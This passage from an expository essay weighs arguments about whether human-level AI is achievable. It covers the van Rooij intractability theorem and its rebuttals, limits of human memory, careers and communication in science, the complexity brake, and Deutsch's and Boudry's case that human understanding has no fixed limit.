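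Rapaport objects that this is not a proof of step 3. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossible in the same sense that solving the halting problem is impossible. Turing proved that result by assuming a solution exists and deriving a contradiction, but they derive none. They examine existing methods and find them inadequate, which at most shows that no *known* mathematics is good enough. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but think a sufficient advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue against the prospect of such an advance. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

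Demanding a logical contradiction may be too strict. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which only the laws of physics rule out, and that is reason enough that few people would invest in one. Those laws are well tested, but no comparable law rules out useful models of complex systems, and weather forecasters already use such models.

Rapaport's objection to step 2 is stronger, because it would still apply if step 3 were true. There is no generic human brain to emulate, and a machine would only have to fall within the range of human ability. Humans also cope with a complex world by using partial models of it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that a model has to ignore most of the world to be useful, since something that tried to take account of everything could never act. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be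 as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

Predicting a complex system is also different from building something that behaves like one. No meteorologist can predict the weather in Paris on a particular day next year, but a climate model can generate a realistic day's weather there. Similarly, a machine could contribute sensibly to a conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to reply appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport said in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he denied that it understood what it was writing.

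Rapaport compares their argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. As an alternative approach, he suggests combining statistical learning with explicitly programmed common sense, but he does not show that this would produce AGI.

### The Ingenia Theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal proof, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. The paper grants that thinking is a kind of computation, so a thinking machine is possible in principle. It claims that producing one by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to supply them. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

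Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has the following parts:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string, of fixed length. Out of the set *B* of all behaviours, humans might display those in the subset *B*ₛ in situation *s*.
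- Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with human behaviours.
- Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which the probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ is at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. This is a very low bar. If a quarter of all behaviours count as human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and a margin of 1/*n*, the program would need to succeed only 25.1% of the time. Ingenia also has to find such a program only with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they do not eventually fall below 1/*n*ᵈ for every fixed *d*.

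To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The problem also has a size limit *k* on programs and a promise that either some efficient program within the limit always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program within the limit is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = ½ and *n* = 10,000, the extra term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so in the second case no program within the limit does noticeably better than guessing.

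The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. It is NP-hard even though the cases are very far apart, which follows from a result the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022. A fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. No one has proved this belief, so the problem's intractability is conditional on it.

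The proof connects the two problems by a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would yield a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give *M* its data, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* = *k*.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh examples.
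4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that no program does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, each attempt by *M* has a fair probability of finding a program that does better than chance, so enough attempts will almost certainly succeed. If none exists, there is nothing for *M* to find. Either way the answer is very probably right, so *M* would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such *M* exists.

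Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy", however impressive it looks, and will differ from humans in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because a fast way of making the pieces and putting them together would be a fast way of making the whole. They also hold that nobody can automate the explanation of minds. If so, that would support premise 3 of the argument from human limits and also count against AGI directly. In press text carried by ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij goes further and calls human-level AGI "impossible". The theorem would not justify that word even if it applied to human behaviour.

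### Which data does the proof concern?

The problem is in step 2 of the reduction. The method *M* is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which might follow any pattern a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could work on human behaviour and fail on such data. That method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

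The proof does work if *M* has to be able to learn from every such distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the original paper defines the task this way. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have broadly accepted this since the 1980s, and building AGI doesn't require a method that can learn everything.

Guerzhoy illustrates the point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "situations" are photographs and "behaviours" are labels, the same proof would show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, but by 2012 researchers had built a neural network that labelled it well. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

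Such tasks are learnable because they have structure. Natural images have parts made of smaller parts, and the neural networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to this. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For instance, a record of human chess moves will mostly follow the rules of chess. A defender of the theorem could say that its distributions are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, because such a program could also generate gibberish that no human would produce.

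A better defence might start from the fact that people with pen and paper can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. Nobody could feasibly learn some algorithms from examples, because they scramble their inputs so thoroughly. This is probably true of cryptographic hash functions, which turn a message into a short code that reveals almost nothing about it. If human behaviour includes working out hashes by hand, part of it may well be unlearnable.

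Guerzhoy answers that such work normally leaves intermediate steps on the paper, which a learner could also see, and that the training data might include code for the algorithm. An AGI could also read the instructions, as people do. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that an unlearnable part of human behaviour matters for AGI.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

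The theorem is also difficult to apply to human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program behaves in a human-like way. If that program is within the size limit, a "method" that ignores the data and prints the program would solve AI-by-Learning for humans. Nobody knows which program to print, but the theorem does not measure how hard it is to discover. Children's learning suggests that less trivial methods exist too, since children learn human behaviour largely from the people around them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain runs a learning method that works on this kind of data, though the child also has the advantages of a body, the ability to ask questions, and whatever evolution has built in.

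*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues from evolution, a physical process that produced language-using organisms on Earth. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the usual assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong. This counts against the broader claim, in the abstract of the 2024 paper, that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It does not refute the theorem, because evolution was not learning from samples of human behaviour. It also does not show that human researchers could carry out a similar search, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

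## How memory, lifespan and communication limit a science

A science might also stay unfinished because people lack the memory, working years or means of communication to complete it, even if they could grasp every truth in it. This version of premise 2 (that humans cannot discover the laws AGI requires) is more plausible because it does not depend on a mysterious truth or a theorem, but it usually supports only a soft limit.

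### Wigner on the end of physics

The physicist Eugene Wigner returned to this worry over almost four decades. In *The limits of science*, Wigner (1950) compared the subject to speculating about the eventual fate of someone very dear. He set accidents aside and asked whether science might still decline in the very distant future, even under the best conditions.

Wigner's later essay *The Problems, Future and Limits of Science*, in his collected works (Wigner, 1995), describes two obstacles. The emotional obstacle is that society may stop supporting science and young people may no longer want to devote their lives to it. The cognitive obstacle is that the human mind's finite capacity may be too small for the problems of future science.

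Wigner connected the two obstacles in a 1987 lecture at Eötvös University, printed in English as *On the Future of Physics* (Wigner, 1999). He said that physics keeps getting more complicated and harder to learn, and that hardly any physicist can know all of it. People who cannot get an overview may lose interest, and if talented young people stop learning science, it will stop developing. On this account, science could end through discouragement before anyone met a problem too hard to solve. Wigner suggested that alien civilisations may not have contacted us because physics became too complicated for them and they found it boring, or perhaps because they destroyed themselves in an arms race. He hoped that he was wrong.

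The step about boredom is doubtful, since a physicist can care a great deal about superconductors without an overview of cosmology. Wigner gave no measurements, but psychologists and economists have since measured several of the limits he had in mind.

### What one mind can hold at once

Working memory holds the information a person is using at a given moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan reviewed the later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and lowered the estimate to about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

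A limit of four items constrains science less than it seems to, because an item can be large. Someone who knows the American agencies can remember the letters FBICIA as two items instead of six. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported on a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours and raised his span from 7 digits to 79. He was a runner, and he grouped many of the digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. Practice had let him pack more into each item without enlarging his working memory.

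The mathematical physicist David Ruelle thinks that mathematics owes much of its form to the short names mathematicians give to structures, such as groups and compact spaces, that are generally not visible in the axioms. These names help mathematicians cope with a brain that is slow, prone to error and has very little working memory. *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics* (Ruelle, 2022) is about mathematics that people write in ordinary language, with jargon and formulae but without relying on a computer in any essential way.

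Ruelle describes following a proof as checking that small pieces from earlier in the text fit together according to rules. Each check can fit into working memory even when the whole proof cannot, so a patient reader could verify a very long proof. But Ruelle does not count step-by-step checking as understanding the proof as a whole.

Some short statements have only very long proofs. For any limit that a computer can calculate from a statement's length, such as 2ⁿ symbols for a statement of *n* symbols, some provable statements have no proof within that limit. Otherwise, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching all texts up to the limit for a proof that a given program halts. If it found none, the program would run for ever. Turing proved that no computer can solve the halting problem for every program.

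Ruelle infers that progress per mathematician should slow over time, at least for those who work without computers. This goes further than Turing's theorem, which guarantees only that intractable statements exist. Mathematicians may have plenty of other statements to prove, and nothing suggests that a science of intelligence needs an intractable one. Still, the record fits his inference. In 1963 mathematicians considered a 255-page proof very long, and by 2022 a fair number of papers ran to several hundred pages.

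### What one career can hold

Long arguments take time to learn, and researchers have only so many working years. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of inventors must learn more than the last before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower field, but if they specialize, they need colleagues who know the rest.

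Jones tested this on the patent records of American inventors from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. A measure of specialisation, based on how rarely inventors switched fields, rose by about 6% per decade, and team size rose by about 17%. In a 2010 study of Nobel Prize winners and other great inventors, he found that their average age when they did their celebrated work had risen by about six years over the twentieth century. They did not make up for the later start by producing more in later life.

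The burden of knowledge explains all three trends, though later starts could also have other causes, such as scarcer jobs or doctorates that grew longer for unrelated reasons. The same burden may also help explain the falls in research productivity that economists have measured.

If these trends continued, the starting age would take 500 years to rise from 30 to 60, and team size would grow about 2,500-fold in that time. Extrapolating over five centuries is unreliable, but the comparison suggests that inventors have mostly dealt with the extra knowledge by dividing it among more people. Jones also found that inventors in fields with more to learn were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but did not start any later. Whether a growing burden of knowledge can stop a science therefore depends largely on how well people can work together.

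### What people can tell one another

Researchers measure the speed of communication in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them. Japanese speakers put less information into each syllable than Vietnamese speakers do, but say more syllables per second.

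In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Coupé and colleagues' figure for speech is higher partly because it accounts for how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, but not from the rest of the conversation.

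A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works for 288 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, they could take in about 2.9 billion bits in that time, or 360 megabytes, which is roughly the size of ten minutes of high-definition video. But the number of bits in a message is a poor measure of its value, since a colleague's short suggestion, such as "try it in two dimensions first", may save someone a year.

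Larger teams also have more conversations to hold. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225, more than 120 times as many. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

If every pair of team members talks for half an hour a week, each member of a team of 5 spends two hours a week on these conversations, and each member of a team of 50 spends 24½ hours. In a team of 81, the conversations would fill a 40-hour week, leaving no time for other work.

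Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the 50 people form ten groups of five, and one member of each group meets the other nine representatives, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 145. Each group has ten pairs, and the representatives have 45 among themselves. However, people in different groups then learn about one another's work only through a representative's summary. That is enough if each group's results are useful without the details. But if a discovery depends on combining details from two groups, and neither representative thought to mention their group's detail, the team will miss the discovery even though its members together know everything they need.

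### When a slowdown becomes a stop

Small working memories, short careers and slow conversation make research take more time and effort. They would stop a science only if it required an insight that depends on more knowledge than anyone can learn in a career, and if that knowledge could not be divided among several people.

If an insight requires three fields and each takes 15 years to master, one person would need 45 years to learn them all, which is longer than a 40-year career. But if three specialists each master one field and explain their results well enough for the others to use, learning to use another field's results might take only two years. Each specialist would then need 15 + 2 + 2 = 19 years of study, leaving 21 years for research.

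Dividing the work usually succeeds because using a result takes much less knowledge than establishing it. An engineer can use a transistor without being able to derive its behaviour from quantum mechanics. Similarly, one of Ruelle's long proofs of short statements may take years to absorb, but other mathematicians can use the theorem as soon as they understand the statement.

Noticing that two results belong together is harder to divide among specialists, since neither may know there is anything to ask. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found an example in medicine. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go cold and numb, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two sets hardly ever cited each other, and apparently nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson saw the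 connection by comparing them, and a small clinical trial later gave his idea some support.

This example partly supports the claim that a science can stop, because it shows that knowledge can lie unused in print for years when nobody combines it. But it also counts against the claim, because Swanson was not a specialist in either subject and needed only one fact from each. A hard limit would require an insight that no such shortcut could reach, and it is difficult to see how anyone could establish that about a theory before it was known. Defenders of closure face the same difficulty, although measured trends at least support the burden of knowledge.

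### Two very long proofs

Two episodes in mathematics come close to the limits of what people can learn and share.

The first is the classification of the finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are products of primes. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which is spread over many papers. Ruelle puts its length at around 10,000 to 20,000 pages.

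Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. One part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with more than 1,200 additional pages. For about twenty years, other mathematicians relied on a theorem whose proof was incomplete, and few of them could tell.

One person could learn even this enormous proof within a career. If it fills 15,000 pages of 3,000 characters each, and each character carries one bit, reading it at 10 bits per second would take 1,250 hours, which is less than a working year. Mathematical text is probably denser than that, but most of the time would go into understanding it. At five pages a day and 250 days a year, a mathematician would need 12 years. The mathematicians who wrote the proof did not need to learn all of it because they had divided it up successfully.

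Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon also began a simpler proof, which they expected to take about 5,000 pages. The first volume appeared in 1994, after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023. They started the project partly because the experts on the original proof were growing old and younger mathematicians had little incentive to learn the details of a solved problem. Knowledge produced by a hundred people can be lost if too few others want to learn it, which is close to what Wigner feared for physics.

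The second episode, which ended less happily, involved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *r* be the product of the different primes that divide any of them. Usually *c* is smaller than *r*, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is only 30. The conjecture is that, for any fixed *e* above zero, *c* is larger than *r*¹⁺ᵉ in only finitely many cases.

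In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They used a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary, and few people could understand them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto and concluded that one step in the third paper did not follow, and that small changes would not repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by oversimplifying it. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but as of 2025 most number theorists outside his circle did not accept the proof.

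If Mochizuki was right, he tried for years to explain an insight to some of the best-qualified people in the world and could not get it across to them, which would be striking evidence that communication can hold up a science. If Scholze and Stix were right, he had no proof, and specialists found one bad step in hundreds of pages. Because the two sides dispute which of these happened, the episode is not a clear case of knowledge that is too large to share. It does show that unfamiliar concepts can take years to assess, since Scholze and Stix identified the step they objected to only after nearly six years.

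### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045, an event he called the singularity. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves replied that this would require brain science to accelerate massively. They argued that a "complexity brake" made such an acceleration unlikely, because researchers typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe a natural system as they learn more about it.

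They thought the brain would be an especially bad case. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have shaped each neural circuit in the brain individually. They say the brain therefore gets harder to understand the more closely people look. Kling thinks the same is true of macroeconomics.

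According to the argument in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows the first approach. It also slows the third, because AI research is itself growing more complex. Duplicating a brain would require both good scans and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

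AI Impacts, a research group, objects that Allen and Greaves's argument is too qualitative to support a date. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, no one can tell whether researchers will reach it by 2045 without measuring both the speed and the distance. Allen and Greaves's claim is also weaker than the argument from human limits, because they supposed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". The brake they describe would delay a singularity without ruling it out.

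In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied mainly that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen's article claimed. If every circuit were designed separately, describing the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But he estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's design is simpler than that of many existing software systems.

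At 10 bits per second, a person could read the 25 million bytes in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's design in about 5,600 hours, or a little under three working years. However, a short description can be very hard to understand. A programmer can write a few lines of code that search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. For more than 250 years, mathematicians could not say whether that search would ever end. The genome is even harder to understand, because its effects depend on the chemistry of a growing body. Kurzweil acknowledged that getting from a genome to a brain is not straightforward. His estimate is a good argument against the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it does not show how long it will take to understand the brain.

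The weakest point in the complexity brake, which Kurzweil's estimate does not address, is Allen and Greaves's claim that people could not create the software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". This is premise 1 again. If a recipe is enough to build AI without that understanding, the brake may slow neuroscience for centuries and hardly affect AI.

### Better concepts and shorter routes

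A general reply to all these worries is that good concepts reduce the amount people have to learn. One of Kling's readers made this point, commenting that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both seem right. Newton's laws brought falling bodies, tides and planetary orbits under one theory, so students no longer had to learn them as separate subjects, but they also gave physicists two centuries of new problems.

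James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as 20 equations. About twenty years later Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of it as four, which undergraduates now learn in a term. The simpler proof of the classification of finite simple groups would similarly reduce how much mathematicians have to learn, if it comes to 5,000 pages. On a smaller scale, the student who memorised 79 digits had less to remember because he grouped them into larger units.

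Jones's figures suggest that better concepts have not fully offset the growth of knowledge, at least among American inventors, because having more to learn has still pushed up their age at first invention. The concepts that make a subject easier to learn also tend to come after the discovery itself. Maxwell had to find his theory without Heaviside's simpler notation, and whoever first works out the laws of intelligence will also have to do it without the simpler explanations that come later.

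But researchers rarely have to make a discovery all at once. They can publish a partial result, others can simplify it, and the next generation can start from the simplified version. The laws of intelligence would be out of reach only if some step toward them took longer than one career, even with the best concepts available, and yielded no useful partial result. Turing's theorem implies that such steps exist in mathematics, because some short statements have no proof of manageable length, whatever definitions people choose. Nobody has given a reason to expect one in the science of intelligence, where researchers can test a partial theory by building something with it.

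## The case that human understanding has no fixed limit

There are two arguments that nothing limits what people can eventually understand, even though short careers and slow communication limit how fast they can learn. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, bases his on the theory of computation. Boudry and colleagues base theirs on what people have already achieved with tools and one another's help.

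### Universal explainers

Deutsch made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument starts from Turing's discovery that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In the 1980s Deutsch extended this idea to physics, arguing that a universal quantum computer can simulate any physical object. A brain is a physical object, so some program must reproduce what a brain does, and that program would be an AGI.

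In Sana's 2025 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch points out that a person can work through the steps of a universal computer by mental arithmetic. Human brains are therefore universal too, and no computer has a greater range. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview, also titled *David Deutsch*, he says that the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory. People can extend both with whatever technology a faster thinker would use.

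The last step is about software. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand any explanation that any other being could. If he is right, an AGI might think faster than people but could not understand anything that people could not.

When someone suggests that human minds can't solve a problem, as McGinn does with consciousness, Deutsch replies that one could say this about any problem. He wants a reason why the problem is insoluble, and he accepts that mathematics supplies such reasons, since logicians have proved some propositions undecidable. But he doesn't think undecidability would make nature unintelligible. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, though they could not make some predictions. He concedes that his view is a philosophical theory,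 which no experiment could refute.

### Running a program and finding it

The theory of computation shows that a program for AGI exists, but not that anyone can find it. Deutsch makes much the same point in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker objects that a universal machine can do everything only with arbitrary amounts of time and computing power. Deutsch answers that the machine mainly lacks knowledge. Once computers are large enough, he says, the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

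Blind search would not create AGI. If a computer had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, it would have tested 4 × 10³⁵ programs, or roughly 2¹¹⁸. That covers every program up to 117 bits long, which is less than 15 characters of text.

Deutsch argues that people don't search blindly but guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. One good criticism can eliminate a huge number of bad ideas at once, which is probably a large part of why science works. But universality sets no limit on how long this process takes to reach a particular answer, so a problem that takes a million years to solve still counts as soluble.

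Deutsch's remarks about apes expose a bigger gap in his argument. He told Patel that intricate changes at the level of neurons could probably give an ape a fully human intellect, despite its smaller memory. If so, apes have had nearly adequate hardware for millions of years without understanding what a prime number is. A brain's ability to run a program is therefore poor evidence that it will ever acquire that program. Deutsch's conclusion depends on the claim that human creativity, unlike anything in apes, is unbounded, and the theory of computation does not establish this. The best evidence for that claim is the range of things people have explained. Boudry and colleagues rely on the same evidence, so the two arguments are less independent than they first appear.

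Patel questions whether all humans are universal explainers. He notes that more than a fifth of American adults scored in the lowest band of a literacy survey, where people cannot do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that, apart from people with brain damage, the difference comes from what people have learned and want to learn. He compares the low scorers to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to take the lessons. Patel then cites the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, and Deutsch suggests that some trait nobody has identified may lead adoptive parents to treat the twins alike. This reply is weak because he cannot say what the trait is. Even if it fails, building AGI requires only that some people, with tools and colleagues, can work out how.

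### The missing idea

In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), whose opening the Oxford Martin School reproduces, Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and he blamed a gap in philosophy.

Programmers normally start by specifying what a program should do. Deutsch asked how anyone could do this for a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that seems to hold galaxies together. Nobody can list the correct outputs without already having the explanation. He concluded that programmers first need a theory of how minds create explanations.

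Deutsch did not think that extrapolating from experience could be that theory. For decades every date he saw began with "19", but he was not surprised when the year 2000 arrived. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet "Creative Blocks"*, several readers answered that this is a problem only for a learner who has seen nothing but dates, and that one who had also seen how counting works would expect 2000 to follow 1999. Another reader partly defended Deutsch, saying that researchers did not yet know how to make a machine find reasonable hypotheses quickly.

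The essay also gave a reason to think the missing idea might be small. Humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so the instructions for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. One of the LessWrong readers pointed out that chimpanzees may already have most of what intelligence needs. If it needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small, but engineers who start from nothing have to build all four.

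Deutsch thinks builders of AGI need an explanatory theory, so he accepts a strong form of premise 1, that building AGI requires certain laws. He rejects premise 2, that humans cannot discover them. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, and said there was no sign that it was imminent.

He still held this view in 2025. He told Sana that large language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed and that he hoped they would improve much further, but that they were heading in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. He said AGI is the one kind of program that nobody understands even in principle. As a sign of progress, he was waiting for a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is, not for anything a machine did. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a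 discussion with him on 30 July 2026 titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that he had not changed his mind.

However, Deutsch has accepted one test that a machine could pass. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The choice of problem matters as much to him as the solution, because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing one's motivations. But if a descendant of today's language models passed the test, its builders would have made an AGI without the theory he says they need. By accepting the test, Deutsch seems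 to allow that premise 1 could be false.

### Brains with tools

Boudry and colleagues first object that their opponents usually discuss what one unaided brain can do. This is misleading, as the limits of our senses show. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or feel a gravitational wave, but physicists study both with instruments that turn them into something people can see or read. Whether humans are "closed" to ultraviolet light therefore depends on whether the instruments count.

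Cognitive scaffolding extends human thought, much as instruments extend the senses. Boudry and colleagues give most weight to the help people get from others, living and dead. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it together.

People can also combine these aids and keep inventing new ones. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, whose abilities are fixed, while humans are like universal computers, which can do something new when given a new program. This comparison has the same gap as Deutsch's argument, because somebody still has to write the program.

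### The visiting anthropologists

Boudry and colleagues illustrate how easy it is to underestimate a species with tools by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago to report on human prospects. The pessimists among them reason that evolution has fitted humans to deal with medium-sized objects, low speeds and weak gravity. No human has travelled near the speed of light or been close to a very massive object, and the space around them is so nearly flat that evolution has built flat geometry into their brains. The pessimists conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes.

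In an earlier version of the story, published in The Conversation in 2019, Boudry adds that the humans of that time had no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments. Almost everything they believed about the wider world was false. The pessimists had plenty of evidence but were still wrong. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet Einstein completed his theory of curved space-time in 1915.

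The story is a good counterexample to inferring permanent ignorance from biology alone. It is much weaker evidence that humans can understand everything, because Boudry and colleagues chose a subject they knew humans had mastered. If there are subjects humans will never understand, nobody can yet identify one to use in the story instead.

A more cautious alien might have correctly predicted that humans would not understand curved space-time for at least another 39,000 years. If discovering the laws of intelligence took nearly as long, AGI would be attainable, but only in the very distant future.

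### Quantum mechanics

Curved space-time is at least related to things people can picture, so Boudry and colleagues also consider quantum mechanics, which the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands.

Quantum mechanics is hard to grasp partly because it replaces ordinary probabilities with amplitudes, which can cancel each other out. Suppose a physicist sends photons (particles of light) one at a time into a device with two routes to the same detector. Each route has an amplitude, and squaring the total for the open routes gives the probability that the detector registers the photon. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but real numbers are enough here.) If the amplitudes are ½ and −½ and the physicist blocks the second route, the detector registers a quarter of the photons, because (½)² = ¼. If she opens the second route, giving the photons another way to reach the detector,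 it registers none, because (½ − ½)² = 0.

Physicists can avoid amplitudes by using the Wigner formulation, but it involves quantities like probabilities that can be negative, which are hardly easier to imagine. Physicists have never agreed on which picture of a quantum state is true, but they make extremely accurate predictions by calculating with whichever formulation suits the problem.

Humans have representational access to the quantum world. Boudry and colleagues argue that imaginative understanding has improved too, mostly through metaphors. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a plum pudding with electrons for plums. Ernest Rutherford then compared it to the solar system, and Niels Bohr modified Rutherford's model before physicists arrived at the modern theory. Metaphors can build on one another. Newton had made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain,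 and Rutherford could then use orbits to explain the atom.

Some of the strangeness of quantum mechanics is also found in ordinary waves. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precise its momentum must be. Similarly, for any wave with spread Δ*x* in position and Δ*k* in wavenumber (a measure of how tightly its crests are packed), Δ*x*Δ*k* is at least ½. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum is its wavenumber multiplied by a constant, ℏ, so Δ*x*Δ*p* is at least ℏ/2.

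Students have to trust the calculations at first. Experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why, though they always need the mathematics too. Boudry and colleagues conclude that any limit here slows understanding rather than stopping it.

Quantum mechanics shows that engineers can build with a theory they find baffling. It is weaker evidence that people could find a theory of intelligence, because physicists had two advantages that a science of intelligence might lack. They could test each picture of the atom against precise measurements, and the theory they ended up with fits into a few short equations.

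### Who has to prove what

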